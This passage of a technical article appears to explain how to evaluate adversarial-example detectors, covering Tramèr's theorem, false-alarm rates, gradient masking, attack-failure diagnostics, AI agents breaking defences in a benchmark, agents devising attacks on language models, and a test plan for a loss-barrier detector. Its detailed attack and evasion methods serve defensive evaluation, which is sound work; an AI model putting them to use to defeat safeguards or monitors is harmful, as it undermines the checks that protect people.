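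Most of the fourteen papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. A designer who claims only to catch certain named attacks has not claimed a breakthrough. The test therefore applies when the results are read as claims about the worst case, which is how many readers will take them.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a detector's claim is true, because a claim that is plausible for some detector can still be false for the one being tested. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors whose claims were not suspiciously high, yet the logit-matching attack by Tramèr's team later reduced its detection rate to zero.

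### How robust are classifiers now?

The comparison depends on the best current classifiers, which have improved slowly. RobustBench's April 2026 standings for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 list a robust accuracy of 44.0% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, 66.6% for the best entry from 2021, and 73.7% for the leading network. The leading network, which its designers trained using 300 million synthetic images, has an accuracy of 93.7% on natural images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

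Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a higher figure of 75.3% for a modified version of the same network under standard AutoAttack. A stronger attack, which substitutes an approximate gradient for the modified part, lowers it to 73.1%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports 76.6% for a network that uses randomness and no adversarial training. The attack averaged gradients over 20 random draws, so this figure is not directly comparable with those for networks without randomness.

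A detection claim at 16/255 is directly comparable to these numbers. A claim at 8/255 must be compared with classifiers tested at 4/255, where Tramèr put the best 2021 accuracy without extra data at about 79%. The current leader's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 73.7% at 8/255 and its 93.7% on natural images, because reducing the attacker's budget cannot lower accuracy.

Robust classifiers are also less accurate on natural images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench for perturbations up to 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Tramèr's construction keeps the detector's natural accuracy, so a robust detector added to an ordinary network would imply a robust classifier that also avoids this drop in accuracy.

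### The loss-barrier results under the same test

Half of the images in the loss-barrier benchmark are adversarial, so the false positive and false negative rates add up to twice the detector's error rate. VGG-16 misclassifies 16.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. Applying Tramèr's formula to the accuracies that Vrabel and colleagues reported gives these values:

| Attack | Budget | False positive plus false negative rate | Implied robust accuracy with detection |
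|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.03, maximum norm | 60.4% | at least 23% |
| BIM | 0.03, maximum norm | 9.6% | at least 74% |
| PGD | 0.03, maximum norm | 16.4% | at least 67% |
| DeepFool | none fixed | 17.2% | at least 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner | none fixed | 12.6% | at least 71% |

The theorem applies only to a detector that withstands every image within the perturbation budget. These numbers come from tests against five named attacks, so nothing about robust classification follows from them.

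If we instead took the BIM result as the worst case at 0.03, it would imply a classifier with at least 74% robust accuracy at 0.015, slightly less than 4/255. That is below the 79% from 2021, so it would not be a record, but it would still be surprising. A nearest-neighbour vote would have brought an ordinary VGG-16 close to the best adversarially trained networks, even though BIM fools that VGG-16 on every image it had classified correctly.

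The FGSM result rules this out. At least one of the two error rates must be 30.2% or more, so the detector fails on at least that share of the pairs of natural and attacked images. These failures, together with the images that VGG-16 misclassifies without an attack, limit the robust accuracy with detection to about 59% at a budget of 0.03. The leading classifier on RobustBench does better at a slightly larger budget without rejecting any images, although it is a far larger network with far more training data.

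For the Carlini-Wagner attack, what the 71% score implies depends on a limit on the size of the change, which the benchmark doesn't set. If the score held against every change with a Euclidean length of up to 2.7, it would imply a classifier with 71% robust accuracy at 1.35, about twice the 36% of the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison. If it held only up to 1.7, it would imply 71% at 0.85, where the best classifier has 66%. Vrabel and colleagues claim neither, and a high score against the minimal changes that Carlini-Wagner makes is weak evidence of robustness to larger ones.

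## How should a detection defence be evaluated?

An evaluation of a detector should measure how often an attacker who knows about it can still get a wrong label accepted. The evaluator can do this in five steps:

1. State what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change an input.
2. Set the detector's threshold on natural data, at a stated false positive rate.
3. Attack the classifier and the detector together.
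4. Count an input as broken if any attack succeeds on it.
5. Release the code, the trained models and anything else that others need to repeat the test.

Evaluators should set the detection threshold before running the attack because the attacker needs to know it. An attack that aims for a score just under the threshold can use the rest of its perturbation budget to fool the classifier.

### The attacker's knowledge and budget

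A detection defence should be evaluated against a claim specific enough to disprove, such as that the detector withstands white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. A single good attack can disprove that claim, whereas the claim that a detector "catches adversarial examples" is too vague to refute. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST, which it describes as standard values. If the detector's owner wants to keep something secret, such as the templates, the evaluator should name it and also report results for an attacker who has it.

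Tramèr and colleagues note that people who propose a defence usually test it with untargeted attacks, since a system that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one. People who propose an attack usually show that it works in the targeted setting, which is harder.

An evaluation should also set a limit on the attacker's computation or state that there is none. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that building a robust defence often looks easier than it is when the evaluator uses only fixed attacks or gives the attacker little computation. Evaluators can allow unlimited computation and report how much each attack used.

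### False alarms when attacks are rare

The evaluator should set the threshold on natural images not used to train the detector, then measure the false positive rate on a second set of unused natural images. Both sets should include images the classifier gets wrong, since a real service receives those too.

Accuracy on a test set that is half adversarial says little about how a detector would perform in such a service. Vrabel and colleagues reported 93.7% accuracy against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. Suppose the detector is right 93.7% of the time on both kinds of image, and that one in 1,000 of a million incoming images is adversarial:

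| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adversarial images | 937 | 63 |
| 999,000 natural images | 62,937 | 936,063 |

The detector flags about 67 natural images for every attack it catches, yet its accuracy is 93.7%. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same images.

A detector that catches 90% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. A rate this low is hard even to measure on CIFAR-10, because the 10,000 test images would produce only about nine false alarms, and the count could easily be four or fifteen by chance.

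The AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it can hide poor performance at the low false positive rates that matter. Two hypothetical detectors illustrate this. Detector A scores 90% of attacked images above every natural image and the other 10% below every natural image. Detector B scores every attacked image above 90% of natural images and below the other 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but at a false positive rate of 5%, A catches 90% of the attacks and B catches none.

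Reporting the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate avoids both problems. SR@5 and SR@1, the attacker's success rates when the detector's false positive rate is 5% and 1%, are suitable measures.

### Attacking the whole system

The attack should optimise against everything that affects the outcome, for example with Selective or Orthogonal PGD. Its loss function also has to be what Tramèr and colleagues call consistent, meaning that a better loss value always corresponds to a stronger attack. They found that many published adaptive attacks lacked this property.

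One example is a defence that has a separate detector for each class and, in one version, predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 1. If the attack raises both by 4, its objective improves from 1 to 5, but the prediction doesn't change because the true class now scores 9. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore fail with this objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the target class's score relative to the highest other score until the target led, then raised it further to avoid rejection.

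After the attack, the evaluator should run the finished image through the real classifier and detector, without any of the substitutes used to compute gradients. The evaluator should also check that the image is within the perturbation budget.

An attacker can choose a different attack for each image, so averaging accuracy over attacks understates the risk. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (*Indicators of Attack Failure*, 2021) tested one component of Hu and colleagues' noise-and-steps detector with two versions of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack. Accuracy was 3% when the attack used cross-entropy and 68% when it used a ratio of logit differences. The average is about 36%, but at most 3% of the images withstood both attacks.

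The evaluator can then report the robust accuracy with detection, counting only images that no attack broke. Testing more images reduces the margin of error, which for a success rate of 50% is about 10 percentage points with 100 images and about 3 with 1,000.

### Releasing what others need

Tramèr and colleagues had the code for every defence they examined, either because it was public or because the designers supplied it on request, and they could find several of the evaluation errors only by reading it. But published code often doesn't run. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code and could reproduce only 46. For most of the rest, they couldn't overcome outdated software libraries or missing instructions in a few hours of work per paper.

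A useful release of a detection defence includes the trained network and a working software environment. For the loss-barrier detector, it would also need the template images, the stored vectors, the number of neighbours k and the threshold, because each of these affects which images pass. Including the adversarial images from the designers' own attacks would let others confirm the reported numbers without rerunning those attacks.

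### Gradient masking

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack could have found an adversarial image had one existed. Gradient masking is the main reason an attack may miss such images. A defence masks gradients when adversarial images exist within the budget but the gradients don't lead an attack to them. Athalye and colleagues, who call this obfuscated gradients, describe three forms. Gradients may be missing or wrong because a step is not differentiable, vary randomly from one run to the next, or shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

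Rounding can produce the last form. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability. If the true class's logit leads all the others by 110, each wrong class has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point. The logits still have ordinary gradients, so an attack that optimises the difference between two logits can proceed as usual.

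The loss-barrier detector's nearest-neighbour vote masks gradients, but its loss curve should cause an attacker fewer problems. The curve's gradients vanish where the network is already nearly certain of the predicted class, and the attacker doesn't need to lower the loss there. At the top of a barrier, the class has a low probability, so cross-entropy gives a usable gradient unless the network itself is built to prevent this.

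### Signs of a weak attack

Four checks can reveal that an attack is failing for reasons other than the strength of the defence.

An attack's success rate should approach 100% as its budget grows. With a budget that covers the whole pixel range, an attacker can replace the image with a natural photograph of another class that the detector accepts. A smaller budget doesn't guarantee success. At 0.5 in the maximum norm, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, which makes correct classification impossible, but a detector can reject grey images. Against the loss-barrier detector, an attacker with an unlimited budget can submit another class's template. The path from the template to itself has no barrier, so an attack that finds no solution with this budget is faulty.

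Giving an attack more steps and random starts shouldn't lower its success rate, and should eventually stop raising it. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence with one detector per class, they doubled the number of PGD steps to 200 and used ten random starts. Accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, which supports their estimate of the remaining accuracy.

Gradient attacks should do better than random search because they use more information. If random images within the budget, or an attack that only queries the system, succeed where PGD fails, the gradients are misleading. RobustBench marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when its query-only attack lowers accuracy more than its gradient attacks do. This check can miss problems because query-only attacks are often weak.

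Evaluators should also attack each component alone. An attack on the undefended classifier should reduce its accuracy to nearly 0%, and an attack that ignores the classifier should be able to lower the detector's score. If either attack fails, a combined attack is unlikely to succeed. This check can also explain why an attack on the full defence stalls, as Tramèr and colleagues' attack on ME-Net did at 15% accuracy. They removed the steps that delete pixels and reconstruct the image, and still could not get the classifier's accuracy below 10% at 8/255, because training on reconstructed images had made the network itself slightly robust.

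### Diagnosing the failure

Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six measurements that software can make during an attack, each with a suggested remedy:

| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are missing or numerically unstable | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty step |
| Gradients are noisy | The loss changes by 10% or more on average across 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over the defence's randomness or over small random changes to the image |
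| The code discards successes | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image from the whole run |
| The attack stops too soon | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the substitute but not the real system | Include every component in the attack |
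| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss function |

The evaluator first checks the gradients on about ten images, because faulty gradients would make a full run pointless. After the full run, the evaluator checks for discarded successes, early stopping and ignored components. If the attack still fails and none of these explains the failure, the evaluator tries an unlimited budget on a few images.

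The third failure was common. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks, which all returned the last image even if an earlier one had worked.

They then re-evaluated seven defences whose original tests earlier researchers had already shown to be wrong. The table gives accuracy under attack on 100 images, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST:

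| Defence | Original attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, logit ratio | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation that saturates the output | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Keeping only each layer's k largest activations | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector, one component | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
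| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Deep Neural Rejection detects adversarial images by treating them as an extra class. The original attack used too few steps and sometimes got stuck in this rejection class, where the image is rejected and the attack fails. The corrected attack ran for more steps and avoided raising the rejection score.

No indicator fired for an ordinary network, whose accuracy under PGD was 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. On five other published robust networks, AutoPGD with an unlimited budget failed on two to five images out of ten, and on a sixth it failed on all ten. Pintor and colleagues consider these evaluations unreliable. Their test shows that the attack can get stuck, but not how far a better attack would lower the accuracy. The absence of warnings doesn't prove that a defence is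 robust either, since the indicators cover only known failures.

The published tests of the loss-barrier detector did not attack the whole system, because every attack optimised against the VGG-16 classifier alone. The images the detector caught had fooled the classifier but had not been designed to evade the detector. To test both together, the attack should also include the loss curve.

### Can software do the testing?

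Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. AutoPGD's results support this for fixed attack programs, which did well against some defences and badly against others. AI agents that can read a defence's code and write new attacks are a different kind of automation.

Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well AI agents can break defences. An agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that the defence misclassifies. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that Google rewrote as exercises for students. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on natural images.

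In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real implementations. The agent worked in four stages, and Carlini and colleagues recorded how many implementations reached each one:

| Stage | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from images to class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
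| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent had a usable gradient, including 20 in which it could not run the defence in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models called functions that didn't exist in it. Failing to run old or complicated code is little evidence of whether a defence is robust. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

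In the conference version, published later in 2025, Carlini and colleagues report higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training. In the first version, however, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

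Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 2025 scores should be read as a lower bound on what agents can do in late 2026. Agents have also begun to invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed attacks on language models without human help, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. On one model, the success rate rose from at most 50% to as much as 80%. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. It did not test image detectors, but the same loop of writing, measuring and revising attacks applies to them.

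The 2020 statement therefore holds for fixed programs, but no longer for automation in general. Attacks still need tailoring to each defence, and agents can now do some of that work. Anyone can verify an agent's successful attack by running the altered images through the defence, but a failed attack is harder to interpret, because the agent may have given up on a software problem or optimised a poor loss function. An evaluator who relies on an agent should therefore apply the checks for weak attacks to its final attempt.

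### A test plan for the loss-barrier detector

The following plan would answer most of the open questions about the detector. The specific numbers are proposals.

The test should start with the VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from the original benchmark, so that the results can be compared with the published ones. A normally trained WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet would add networks on which Level Set Traversal is known to work. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network would show whether the barrier is harder to remove after adversarial training, and whether the detector adds anything to the network's own robustness.

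The templates and stored vectors should come from training images. For each CIFAR dataset, half of the 10,000 test images can be used to set the threshold and the other half to measure the false positive rate. Attacks can also start from 1,000 of the images in the second half. The detector needs a finer score than a vote among neighbours before the threshold is set. A vote among five neighbours, for example, has only six possible outcomes, so it can't be set to a false positive rate of exactly 1%. One option is the distance to the nearest stored natural vectors minus the distance to the nearest attacked ones.

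Suitable maximum-norm budgets are 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, with the full pixel range as a check on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Level Set Traversal ended at an average distance of about 18/255, so the 16/255 budget would probably include many of its images. Euclidean budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 would cover attacks that concentrate their changes in fewer pixels.

The attacks should run from simple to complex:

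1. The five original attacks and AutoAttack, with no knowledge of the detector, plus Carlini-Wagner with κ raised in stages to 40. These give a baseline and show whether detection depends on low-confidence images.
2. PGD that lowers the highest loss on the curve, for each wrong class in turn. If that loss falls below 0.69, the network gives the target class more than 50% at every sampled point, including the suspect image. The image then fools the classifier and has almost no barrier.
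3. Selective and Orthogonal PGD with a smooth version of the detector's score, in case the detector rejects curves that are too flat.
4. Level Set Traversal from the template, clipped to the budget and followed by the better of the two preceding attacks.
5. A search that uses only the predicted label and the detector's decision, as a check for masked gradients.

Running the second attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images should take hours rather than days on one modern graphics processor. With ten blends per step, 200 steps, nine wrong classes and five random starts, it requires 90 million gradient computations. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the attack could target the ten most likely wrong classes. On any dataset, it should pick new blends at each step so that it doesn't miss a peak between fixed ones, and the final check should use every point on the detector's curve.

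The evaluator should repeat the test under several template conditions:

| Template condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| One fixed template, known to the attacker | White-box security, the main result |
| Ten different choices of that template | How much the results depend on one photograph |
| One fixed template, unknown to the attacker | How much protection comes from secrecy |
| Five fixed templates at once, all known | Whether one perturbation can remove several barriers |
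| A random template for every input | Whether averaging over templates defeats randomness |

Two variations would show what the detector's performance depends on. The first uses only the suspect input's own loss for its predicted class, without the rest of the curve. The second is the full detector, trained on four of the original attacks and tested on the fifth.

For every network, budget and template condition, evaluators should report the robust accuracy with detection, and SR@1 and SR@5 for each attack and for the best attack on each image. They should also report separate false positive rates for images the classifier gets right and wrong, the median change needed to evade the detector compared with that needed to fool the classifier alone, and the computing time per image. The barrier heights of images that evade the detector would show whether the attack removed the barrier or exploited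 another weakness, such as the vote.

An SR@5 above 90% at 8/255 with a known template would be strong evidence against the detector. If the evading images also had barriers as low as those of natural images, the result would be evidence against using the barrier as a signal, and a better final classifier would not help.

The evaluation would favour the detector if the VGG-16 system kept a robust accuracy with detection above 44% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 under all five attacks, and if those attacks passed the checks for weakness. The network Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 achieves 44% without rejecting any inputs. A figure close to VGG-16's natural accuracy of 83% should first raise doubts about the attacks, because by Tramèr's theorem it would imply an exceptionally robust classifier at 4/255.

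Other outcomes would support narrower claims. If attackers succeed only with two or three times the usual change to the image, the barrier makes attacks harder. If the detector works only while the template is secret, its security depends on that secrecy. If a detector that uses only the suspect image's own loss does equally well, the barrier contributes nothing, even if the scores are high. If the attacks fail even with the full pixel range, the test is inconclusive and the evaluator needs a better attack.
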